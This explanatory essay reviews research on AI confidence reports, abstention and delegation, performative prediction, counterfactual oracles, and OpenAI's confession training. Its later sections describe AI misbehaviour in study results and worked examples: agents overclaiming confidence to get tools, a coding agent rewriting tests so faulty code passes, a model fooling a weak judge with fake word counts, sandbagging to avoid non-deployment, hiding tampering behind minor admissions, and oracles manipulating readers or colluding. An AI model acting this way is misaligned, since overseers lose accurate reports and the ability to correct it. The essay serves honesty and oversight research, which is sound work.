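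A model might also abstain because a question looks hard, regardless of its own confidence. The researchers therefore measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, and what the question's wording and topic were. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on GPT-4o's abstentions as any of these. But all the predictors together left most of what determined the abstentions unexplained. Their pseudo-R² was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

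### Changing the confidence or changing the rule

Phase 3 used steering to test whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers had access only to Gemma's activations. As in the experiments on stated confidence, they computed a steering vector as the difference in average activations between two groups of 25 correct answers. This time, Gemma strongly favoured its answer over abstaining in one group and only weakly in the other. They then tested 500 other questions, adding or subtracting the vector at the last token before the answer.

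Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, close to the 55.1% it had scored when it had to answer every question.

Steering could have worked in two ways. Suppose Gemma normally abstains on 40% of questions at a confidence of 0.4 and on 20% at 0.6. If steering raises its confidence from 0.4 to 0.6 and it then abstains on 20%, its confidence has changed and its policy has not. If its confidence stays at 0.4 and it abstains on 20% anyway, the policy has changed. To separate the two, the researchers fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention for the steered runs and another for the unsteered runs, and compared the curves at the same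 confidence. Changed confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect of steering and changed policy for 26.2%. (A further part went through neither, and in a logistic model the shares need not add up to 100%.)

The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers measured the change in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best real option minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. The measure therefore nearly duplicates the outcome. The steering vector has a similar weakness, because the researchers chose the 50 questions used to build it partly by the probability of abstaining. Adding the vector might just make the abstention option less likely, without involving any estimate of correctness.

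Two other experiments avoid this problem by taking their vectors from a setting without abstention. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) describes directions in the model's activations that track its uncertainty between the answer options of a factual question. The same directions carried over to its stated confidence and to a task in which it could delegate, and steering along them changed how often it delegated. Removing them had a weaker and less consistent effect, so they can influence delegation, but the model does not depend on them alone. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) steered Gemma 4 31B along a direction for stated confidence, derived from its activations just after it had answered. This also shifted its later decisions to abstain. Together with Phase 3, these results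 make it likely that something like confidence helps cause abstention in these models.

### Following a threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers intervened on the policy instead. They gave the models a threshold between 0 and 100% and told them to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it was above the threshold. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would weigh its confidence and the threshold equally. At a confidence of 80%, it would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed 80%.

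| Model | Abstentions in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold in Phase 2 | Weight of own confidence relative to the instructed threshold | Instructed threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstains half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |

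All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and at every threshold their Phase 1 confidence still helped to predict which questions they would skip. The instructions thus changed the models' policy for abstaining, but the models still used their underlying confidence estimates. Only DeepSeek came close to weighting confidence and the threshold correctly. GPT-4o, when told to answer if it was more than 50% confident, would have abstained on more than half of the questions where its confidence was 80%.

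In Phase 4, the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence again after giving it the threshold. This new measure correlated with abstention at −0.91, compared with −0.69 for the Phase 1 measure. The threshold had almost no separate influence, because the new probabilities already reflected it. An overseer who takes token probabilities from an agent that knows the release threshold will get something closer to the agent's decision than to its estimate. The company should therefore measure them in a copy of the conversation that doesn't mention the threshold.

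Whether a model abstains at all depends heavily on the prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. They also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. So the study is good evidence about how models abstain when they do, but a company could not infer from it that its own agent will abstain.

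### Readiness to commit

After Phase 1, the researchers also showed each model its answer in a separate pass and asked it to rate its confidence with the same ten phrases as in the line-break experiments. These ratings predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities. Yet in all four models, adding the ratings to the token probabilities improved predictions of abstention, and in Gemma the ratings predicted it better than the token probabilities did.

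In a follow-up by Kumaran, who also led the four-phase study, models first answered a question and rated their confidence, without knowing that anything would follow. They then saw their answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know". Four models that do not reason in writing each answered two sets of questions, giving eight comparisons. Phrase ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

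This gap alone would prove little. A perfectly calibrated model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8 would show it too. Its confidence would predict its abstentions perfectly but its correctness much less well, since seven in ten of the answers it withholds at 0.7 would be right. Any signal that a model acts on could show such a gap, even if the signal were only an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

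Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit, but its ability to predict correctness fell to near chance. Four models that reason in writing also showed this pattern. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as an indication of how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

If the stated confidence of 0.95 from the billing company's agent works like this, it is connected to what the agent does, as a self-assessment should be. But part of it reflects a readiness to submit the change that is unrelated to whether the change works. The company would learn more about correctness from the token probabilities, if its supplier provides them.

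### Delegating to a teammate

Picking a fifth option from a list is an easy way to act on low confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a harder task, in which each model played a game with a simulated teammate. The model first saw a record of questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, then decided whether to answer or delegate each new question. The goal was to maximise the number of questions the team got right. Nobody asked the model to rate its confidence, so it could not do well by imitating how people talk about their uncertainty.

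A model might still delegate because a question looks hard for anyone, so Ackerman controlled for the topic, the length of the question and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation that remained after these controls (the partial correlation) between a model's decision and whether it had answered the question correctly in an earlier test was never above 0.3. Correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of the model's token probabilities in the earlier test. With that measure, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. Squaring these figures shows that correctness accounts for at most 9% of the remaining variation, and token probabilities for at most about a quarter.

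Some of the slack came from habits that have little to do with confidence:

- OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in all but one of their tests. Some models hardly delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect.
- Models misread cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were features of questions the model was good at. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on such questions.
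- On questions that the models chose to answer, their answers differed from those in the earlier test almost 30% of the time, so the confidence measured beforehand may not have been the confidence they had during the game.

A team that used both players' strengths should beat the better of the two playing alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Newer models generally showed a stronger link than older ones. The newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may do better.

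Wang and colleagues found an even weaker link between confidence and action. Their models kept answering however high the penalty for errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions matched the choice implied by their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer changed almost nothing.

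This is hard to reconcile with the four-phase study, in which a DeepSeek model abstained on 82% of the questions. The model versions and questions differed, and so did the form of the choice. In the four-phase study, the prompt either urged caution or stated the confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, and the model had to work out that a penalty of 9 means answering only when its confidence is at least 0.9. The models may fail at this conversion more than at estimating their confidence. If so, a few lines of ordinary code could do the conversion for them without error.

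### Words and training

Models that reason in writing can also react to their own words. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested this by inserting a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt partway through a model's reasoning, then recording whether the model answered the problem or handed it to a tool. In all 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, doubt led to more delegation than confidence did, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. The difference exceeded 60 points for some models served by commercial providers, while Gemma 4 31B barely reacted on one task, where it almost never delegated anyway.

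The written sentence strongly affected the model's decisions but did little to improve them, because the problems where it changed the decision were only weakly related to those the model could not solve alone. An agent that reads its own "0.7" may likewise hand over a change it would have got right.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's confidence and its actions. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, and in the other it chose whether to answer or defer. Before any special training, its stated confidence matched the uncertainty in its direct answers better than chance. When the researchers trained it only on the second task, with the labels "answer" and "delegate", its stated confidence improved as well. Intervening on the relevant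 activations changed the confidence reports but left the accuracy of the answers largely intact.

So in this model, reports and decisions draw on shared information, and the answers are at least partly separate from both. That is encouraging for a company that wants to adjust confidence reports without making the code worse. But reports and decisions cannot be trained in isolation. If the company taught its agent to hand over more changes, the agent's reported confidence would probably shift too, and the company would have to check its calibration again.

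### Acting on the signal from outside

If a model's confidence is a usable signal but the model acts on it poorly, a program outside the network can act on it instead. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) first asked nine models to estimate how likely they were to know the answer before starting each problem, and how likely their answer was to be right after finishing. In most models, accuracy rose with both estimates, but reasoning length had no consistent relationship to them. When confident, Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time, while several open-weight models reasoned for longer. No model reliably put extra effort into the problems it was unsure of.

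The researchers then built a harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing the model itself. It works as follows:

1. The model gives the first number, solves the problem, and gives the second number with a short reason for it.
2. A small classifier takes the two numbers and either accepts the answer or orders another attempt. The researchers fitted it beforehand on 100 other problems with known answers.
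3. A new attempt starts from the earlier answers, their confidence and the reasons for doubt. It does not include the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model into the same mistake.
4. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model picks one of them by reading the reasoning, without seeing any confidence numbers.

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and image reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them gave 53.7% accuracy at an average cost of $1.42. Nearly all of the improvement came on problems where the model had low or middling confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the low-confidence group and fell from 67% to 64% in the high-confidence group.

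It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the confidence numbers, because extra attempts help even when they are assigned at random. Cao and colleagues compared the full harness with random retries on 100 problems, using the same average number of attempts for both. A single attempt got 44.0% right, random retries 45.7% and the full harness 47.0%. A difference of 1.3 points on 100 problems could easily be chance. The confidence numbers did help identify answers that needed no further work. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random.

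Confidence varied a good deal from one problem to another but hardly at all between attempts at the same problem. Always choosing the attempt with the highest confidence did no better than making a single attempt. A company could use such confidence scores to decide which of its agent's changes to review, but not to choose between two drafts of the leap-year fix.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a favourable case, chosen because it was the only one of the nine models to pass all of the researchers' checks on discrimination and calibration. Most of the others reported confidence that ranked their answers usefully but was far too high. GPT-OSS's confidence after answering, for example, had an AUROC of 0.87 but a calibration error of 0.41. Fitting the classifier to the two numbers it reported cut that error to 0.06.

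Monitoring and self-regulation are therefore only loosely linked in these models, and in the billing example this can lower the company's earnings. With half of the changes at 0.95 and half at 0.7, reviewing everything earned an average of 4.25 per change, and merging only the 0.95 changes without review earned 5.25. Suppose the company lets the agent decide, and the agent has the right threshold of 0.9 but applies it as gradually as GPT-4o did in Phase 2. It will merge 56% of the better changes and 27% of the worse ones without review. The average falls to about 3.74, less than the 4.25 the company would earn by ignoring the agent's confidence and reviewing everything. Applying the 0.9 threshold as a fixed rule to the same confidence numbers would bring the average back to 5.25.

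The agent's own decisions could still be better than an outside rule based on its confidence if it held back for good reasons that its confidence doesn't reflect. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer contained information that helped predict abstention even after accounting for both kinds of confidence. The researchers could not identify this information, but it probably wasn't knowledge of which answers were wrong, because a probe for correctness at the same position added nothing to the prediction. An outside rule that ignored it would have lost little on those trivia questions. A coding agent may have better reasons to hold back, such as a test it could not run, and it would need to report those to the company separately from its confidence score.

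## How a report can change the outcome it predicts

When the billing agent reports 0.7 for its leap-year fix, the eleven lines are already written, so the estimate cannot affect whether they are correct. Overseers often want an estimate before the work starts. A company might ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at a long task, and use the answer to decide how much time and which tools to give it. The estimate then affects the chance of success it describes. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of forecasting "performative prediction". Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest reports when the report can affect the outcome.

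### An agent that gains by overclaiming

Suppose an overseer gives more time and better tools to agents that report more confidence. An agent that reports r then succeeds with probability

q = 0.4 + 0.4r.

The AI succeeds 40% of the time if it reports a success probability of 0 and 80% of the time if it reports 1. A reported probability r is accurate only if r = 0.4 + 0.4r, which gives r = 2/3. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

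The developers train the agent with the Brier score, where lower is better. The expected score is still (r − q)² + q(1 − q), but the agent's report r now changes q, so the agent can change both terms.

| Report r | True chance q | Inaccuracy, (r − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
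| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The agent scores best by reporting 1, although it will fail one time in five. Overclaiming adds 0.04 to its penalty for inaccuracy but makes success more predictable, which reduces the penalty by 0.062. The developers reward only accuracy, not obtaining tools or having work accepted, and that is enough to push the agent's reports towards certainty.

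The same incentive can favour underclaiming. If the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.4r, the only accurate report, the fixed point, is 1/3, with an expected loss of 0.222. If the agent reports 0, it gets the fewest tools and fails 80% of the time, but its expected loss falls to 0.2. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses the general case in which the outcome moves towards the report. The agent gains by overclaiming if the fixed point is above one half and by underclaiming if it is below, and has no reason to do either if it is exactly one half.

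An overseer may instead give more help to agents that report doubt. If the chance of success is 1 − 0.5r, the fixed point is again 2/3, but the agent does best by reporting 0.625, which makes its true chance about 0.69. Chan finds a similar reversal when extreme forecasts make an outcome less certain, as when voters stay home because a forecaster has called their candidate a sure winner.

Penalties for misreporting only partly solve the problem. Suppose an auditor adds a penalty of (r − 2/3)² to the agent's loss in the first example. The agent's best report then falls from 1 to about 0.72. Larger penalties bring it closer to 2/3, but Chan proves that none makes it reach 2/3. Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster the same amount whatever happens, so that only the audit penalty depends on the report. The auditor then needs an independent way to tell how far the report is from 2/3, and an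 overseer who had one would have little need for the report. Chan also doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### How inaccurate the best report can be

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study the problem for all such rules, assuming that the forecaster knows how the outcome will respond to each possible report. They find that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better. They also find that if the response is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family of smooth functions, there is zero probability that the best report is a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

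The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Let G(r) be the expected score, with higher now being better, of an accurate report r. Let G′ be the slope of G and G″ its curvature. For a yes-or-no question, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − q = q′ × G′/G″,

where q′ is how fast the true chance changes with the report. The slope measures what the forecaster gains by shifting the outcome, and the curvature measures what it loses by misreporting. With the quadratic (Brier) rule, G′/G″ is r − ½. If L is the most that the true chance can change per unit of report, the error is at most L × |r − ½|. In the first example this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly the gap between the report of 1 and the true chance of 0.8.

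The bound could help an overseer who knows roughly how much their reactions matter. If L is 0.05, the incentive can distort the report by at most 0.025, which is small compared with the calibration errors measured in current models. If L is 0.4, the distortion could be as large as those errors.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random ways in which the outcome could respond to the forecast and found the best report in 948 of them, abandoning the rest because the calculation took too long. The best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, and more than 0.138 away in a quarter of the cases, measured by Euclidean distance, which combines the errors on all five outcomes. The simulations were simple, with probabilities that responded linearly to the forecast, so the figures give only a first idea of how large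 the problem might be elsewhere.

For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. If G(r) = e^(Kr), then G′/G″ is 1/K at every report. With K = 40, the agent in the first example does best by reporting 0.683, when the true chance is 0.673. But the rule penalizes misreports unevenly. A small misreport lowers the agent's expected score almost 800 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so a model trained with this rule might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this unevenness, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

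With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. The smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks at best in proportion to L. An overseer who asks which of three faults caused a crash therefore cannot rely on this repair. Asking a yes-or-no question about each fault and adding the scores would not help, because the total is itself a proper scoring rule for the three-way question.

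Even a forecaster that reported only fixed points might have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives the system no incentive to choose the forecast that saves the bank. Under the exponential rule above, the system would score best near 90%.

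One way to remove this incentive is to train the forecaster in rounds, fitting each new report to the previous round's results and ignoring the new report's own effect. If the agent in the first example starts by reporting 0, it succeeds 40% of the time, so it next reports 0.4. It then succeeds 56% of the time and reports 0.56, and its later reports approach 2/3. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% ends up near 10%, and one that starts at 70% ends up near 90%. The starting point determines the result, which may still be bad, but the forecaster has not selected it to improve its score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can also reach fixed points in this way under suitable conditions.

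### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A second approach removes the report's effect on the occasions that count. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, which is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. They worry that a very capable oracle would manipulate its users through its answers, and they assume that at least one possible answer would persuade the users to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

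1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system will later be able to check, such as what a company's profit will be next quarter.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device determines whether anyone will read the answer.
3. Usually people read it. Before they do, they shut the oracle down with a reward of 0.
4. Occasionally nobody reads it, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

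The oracle's reward is I × S, where S is its answer's score under a proper scoring rule and I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can influence the world only through its readers. If anyone reads the answer, the reward is 0 whatever they do, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. If nobody reads it, the answer cannot affect the outcome, and the oracle maximizes its expected score by answering honestly. Its best answer is therefore what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

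In the worked example, suppose an agent whose report goes unread gets only the basic tools and succeeds 40% of the time. Its best report is now 0.4, which has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.6 for a report of 1. But an overseer who reads 0.4 and follows the usual rule provides some extra tools, which raise the chance of success to 0.56. The report is accurate for an agent without the extra tools, and the overseer can work out the 0.56 only by knowing how much those tools help.

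Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company's profit stayed at its basic level. If investors and customers read it, the profit became 70% of the basic level plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a basic level of 6, the trained network would predict 6, but the profit would be 7.8 if they read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true when read. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those that were read. The design removes the incentive to influence readers, but an honest prediction can still influence them.

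### Costs and objections

The overseer has to give up some information. In the earlier billing example, seeing the agent's confidence was worth 1 per change, so ignoring a random 5% of its reports would reduce that value by an average of 0.05 per change. It would also slow learning, because the agent would receive only one score for every 20 tasks.

Checking an answer can take more effort. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. Otherwise the oracle never receives the score that makes its other answers useful. Critics of the design also argue that an oracle capable of manipulating its readers might instead manipulate the automatic scoring system, and nobody could inspect its answer in time without reading it. A simple program that compares a number with a public record would be harder to manipulate than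 a person, but many questions have no such record.

The design also requires an oracle that aims only at its score on the current question. If it valued the rewards of later versions of itself, it could still gain by influencing today's readers. Shutting it down ends the current episode but doesn't determine what it values. Even an oracle with the right aim might produce a harmful message by chance early in training, though the reward would not make such messages more likely.

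Using several oracles can bring back the original problem. Suppose two of them predict the profit of the company above, and each has a separate 1% chance of going unread. When one goes unread, people nearly always read the other, so the unread oracle learns to predict a profit that the other's prediction has already influenced. If both learn from the same results, their predictions rise to about 10.4, close to the self-confirming 10.5, without any attempt at manipulation. The operators could prevent this by using one random signal to withhold both predictions, but they may not know about every other oracle working on the question.

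Armstrong describes a deliberate version in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each of two oracles might hide in its answers a design for a new AI system that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. An oracle would benefit when people read the other's answer but not its own. Without communicating, each would have to reason that its own cooperation makes the other's more likely. Armstrong notes that this depends on how the oracles make decisions and on the precautions people take. It is a remote worry for an agent that reports one number about a software task, but two forecasters could influence each other's training data without any such reasoning.

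Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. A confidence score with one decimal place is close to this. Such a short message leaves little room for persuasion, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the worked example, where the agent only has to replace 0.7 with 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking a low-bandwidth oracle questions where giving an answer can make it come true.

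### Shielding beliefs from goals

A counterfactual oracle only predicts, but an agent that also acts has goals, which might distort its beliefs before it reports anything. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski (2019) asks whether such an agent needs a part that learns only to be accurate and is protected from the part that pursues goals.

Learning to predict is different from learning to act. If an agent gives a fix a 0.7 chance of passing its tests and the fix fails, the result shows that the forecast should have been lower. But if the agent merges the fix and the company loses money, the result doesn't show whether another fix would have done better, so the agent needs some estimate of what its alternatives were worth. In actor-critic learning, a common arrangement, a component called the critic learns to predict future reward, and another called the actor learns to choose actions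 that raise the prediction.

The arrangement fails if the critic also learns to raise the prediction, because it can then predict a high reward whatever happens. Demski therefore says the predictive part must be "incorruptible". An early example of corruption comes from classifier systems, programs John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which small rules passed credit to one another for useful work. Some rules accumulated a lot of credit by activating useful rules while contributing almost nothing themselves.

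Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), illustrates the danger with a camper who hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. Suppose a single learning signal changes his whole brain to make such unpleasant experiences less likely. He becomes less inclined to camp there again, which is sensible, but also less inclined to open his eyes when he hears the noise and less able to recognise a spider. Similarly, if a single signal trained every part of a coding agent to avoid having its changes rejected, the agent might learn to write better code, but also to run fewer tests and to interpret failed tests as passes.

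Demski is nevertheless dissatisfied with a strict division, because an agent cannot study everything and needs its goals to direct its attention and effort. The billing agent should investigate calendar rules before the colour of the invoice header, and only its goals make the calendar rules more important. But if its goals determine which tests it runs, they could also lead it to avoid the tests most likely to lower its confidence.

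A reply in the discussion under Demski's post suggests a compromise modelled on the brain. Goals influence what a person looks at, which memories the brain replays and how strongly it learns from each event, while the evidence alone determines the direction of learning. In a simple version, the new forecast is

f + η(c − f),

where f is the old forecast, c is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the agent's goals. After a failure, a forecast of 0.7 falls to 0.63 if η is 0.1 and to 0.693 if η is 0.01. No choice of η can make it rise.

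This protection is incomplete. Suppose 70% of the agent's changes succeed, but it learns twice as much from each success as from each failure. If the learning rates are small, its forecast settles at around 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or 0.82. The agent becomes overconfident even though each update is in the right direction. Its goals can safely make it learn more about invoices than about logos, but not more from successes than from failures. The reply allows for this problem by giving goals only partial influence and having other fixed processes also mark events as important.

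### Whether an agent would keep the shield

Demski's second worry is about agents that can redesign themselves or build successors. Researchers say that a design "tiles" if an agent with that design would choose to pass it on. An agent with a protected predictive part seems to have two separate aims, achieving its goals and predicting accurately. If the protection got in the way of its goals, the agent might leave it out of its successors, and they would lose the part that made it possible to learn how to act.

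Byrnes objected in a comment under the post and later developed his argument in *Reward Is Not Enough*. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that understood this would want to keep the shield. People don't need their pocket calculators to share their goals, and would gain nothing by rewiring them to give more pleasant answers. Similarly, Byrnes would not want to retrain the low-level parts of his own vision to produce pleasant experiences. He acknowledges that the argument applies only to parts that do not themselves pursue goals with great skill. Two parts that did might try to deceive or take over each other.

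Demski largely accepted the reply and conceded that talk of two agents had been too dramatic. A predictive part that adjusts itself towards accuracy, without planning how to become more accurate, is hardly an agent. Demski also came to see one standard learning method, which adjusts actions directly from later rewards, as a plausible counterexample to the claim that learning to act always requires a separate predictive part. The discussion consists of arguments and comparisons with brains, and nobody in it tested whether an AI system would keep such a shield.

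Byrnes and Demski agree that the danger lies between the stage when a system is not yet capable of corrupting its own beliefs and the stage when it may understand why it should keep them accurate. Byrnes calls this gap the "Fraught Valley". Developers could narrow it by making tampering harder and by teaching the system the relevant concepts before it learns much about itself. Demski adds that letting the predictive part see the rest of the system's plans would help, because it could then allow for attempts to mislead it. Demski can imagine cases in which a false belief really would serve a still more capable system's goals, and is willing to trust that system's judgment. An overseer who relies on the system's estimates would have less reason to accept its false beliefs.

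Protecting an agent's beliefs also does not guarantee honest reports. The agent in the worked example can correctly believe that it will succeed 80% of the time if it reports 1, and a more accurate belief only helps it find the report with the lowest loss. Byrnes discusses an AI system that tries to invent a better solar panel and tells its developers about its work. If a single reward trains both activities, the system may learn to choose words that get the panel built. Byrnes suggests training its words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication, unaffected by progress on the panel, but offers no specific plan.

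## Training self-reports that earn nothing from their consequences

Two later designs go further than Byrnes's suggestion of a separate reward for honest communication. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to write a report after each answer and rewards that report only for honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that only estimates probabilities and whose training ignores the effects of its estimates.

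### A second report with its own reward

OpenAI calls the second report a confession. The model first answers the user and earns its usual reward. It is then asked to list the objectives a good answer should have met, say whether its answer met each one, and mention any uncertainties or conflicts. Another language model, the judge, scores this report only for honesty. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in, except that the model keeps any reward from its misconduct and earns a second one for reporting it.

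Suppose the billing agent can't fix the leap-year fault, so it rewrites the test to make the faulty code pass. The passing test earns it a reward of 1, and its self-report earns another 1 if the judge accepts it. The judge accepts 50% of false denials of cheating and 90% of true admissions, so the agent earns an average of 1.5 if it denies cheating and 1.9 if it admits it. If the developers took back the first reward after every admission, admitting would earn an average of only 0.9, and training would favour denial.

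Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even when cheating is the easiest way to earn the reward for the answer. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it does best by cheating. Confessing to the cheating is easy, because the model can point to the line it changed in the test and the judge only has to look at that line. Honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true admission more often than it accepts a lie, so the argument doesn't assume that the judge is impossible to fool. If it were, the developers could use it to grade the answers and wouldn't need confessions.

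The argument holds only if the model can tell that it has done something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to leave a failure out of their confessions when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. An agent that rewrites a test has evidence of what it did, but one that believes a false leap-year rule will report in good faith that its code handles all dates. Confessions, like confidence estimates, therefore tend to miss consistent errors.

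### A judge that could not count

The OpenAI researchers trained a model against a weak judge to find out what happens when a model can fool its judge. The tasks set a number of words for each sentence. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef who tries a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the rules.

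The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising and came close to 100%. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that its sentences did not match the word counts it had given them. Barak and colleagues think this worked because the failure was easy to admit, and because even a poor judge can confirm a mistake once someone has pointed it out. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to deceive a judge in its answers while becoming more honest with the same judge in its confessions. However, the case is favourable because anyone can check the confession by counting the words in one sentence.

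In a follow-up, the researchers improved the training and tested the model on tasks unlike those used in training. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour, and a separate model classified the confessions. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model's confessions usually reported good behaviour or didn't mention the subject. When the model had behaved badly, training made its confessions more likely to report that it had failed an objective because of that behaviour, and less likely to report uncertainty.

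Results seemed to get worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, and some models then give wrong answers on purpose. After training, fewer confessions on this test counted as full admissions. In most of the cases the researchers inspected, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the 50% rule. Whether this is a real regression depends partly on whether an admission has to include the motive. An overseer would want the motive, because without it they can't tell a model that hides its ability from a weak one. The overseer could also find out the motive by rerunning the test without the 50% rule.

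Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors, which are programs that check a model's behaviour for certain properties. Monitors often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though adding the confession sometimes helped. In several of these tests, the monitor had to detect whether a hint had influenced the model, which a confession form isn't designed to reveal. A model may answer every question on the form honestly and still omit a problem that no question covers.

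### When the report is that nothing went wrong

Critics of confessions accept that admissions are easy to check, since the judge knows where to look, but point out that denials are not. To check a report that nothing went wrong, the judge has to search the whole answer, which is as hard as grading it in the first place.

Suppose the billing agent has tampered with the tests so subtly that the judge would discover it only 1 time in 100. Suppose also that the judge would misunderstand a truthful explanation and mark it as inaccurate 1 time in 20. The agent then gets an average reward of 0.99 for keeping quiet and 0.95 for confessing, so it does best by admitting to a minor fault, such as a badly chosen variable name, and leaving out the tampering.

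Developers could add a bonus B for the most serious true admission. Confessing would then earn 0.95(1 + B), which is more than 0.99 if B is above about 0.04. But if the judge understood the explanation only 1 time in 5, B would have to be almost 4. A bonus that large would give the agent an incentive to invent offences. It would also reward committing real ones, unless the developers kept the bonus from reinforcing the answer as well as the admission. Developers could instead give the judge more computing time than the agent, or set up tasks with a cheat they know about and reward the agent for reporting it. For this last remedy to work, the agent's honesty would have to carry over to cheats that the developers don't know about.

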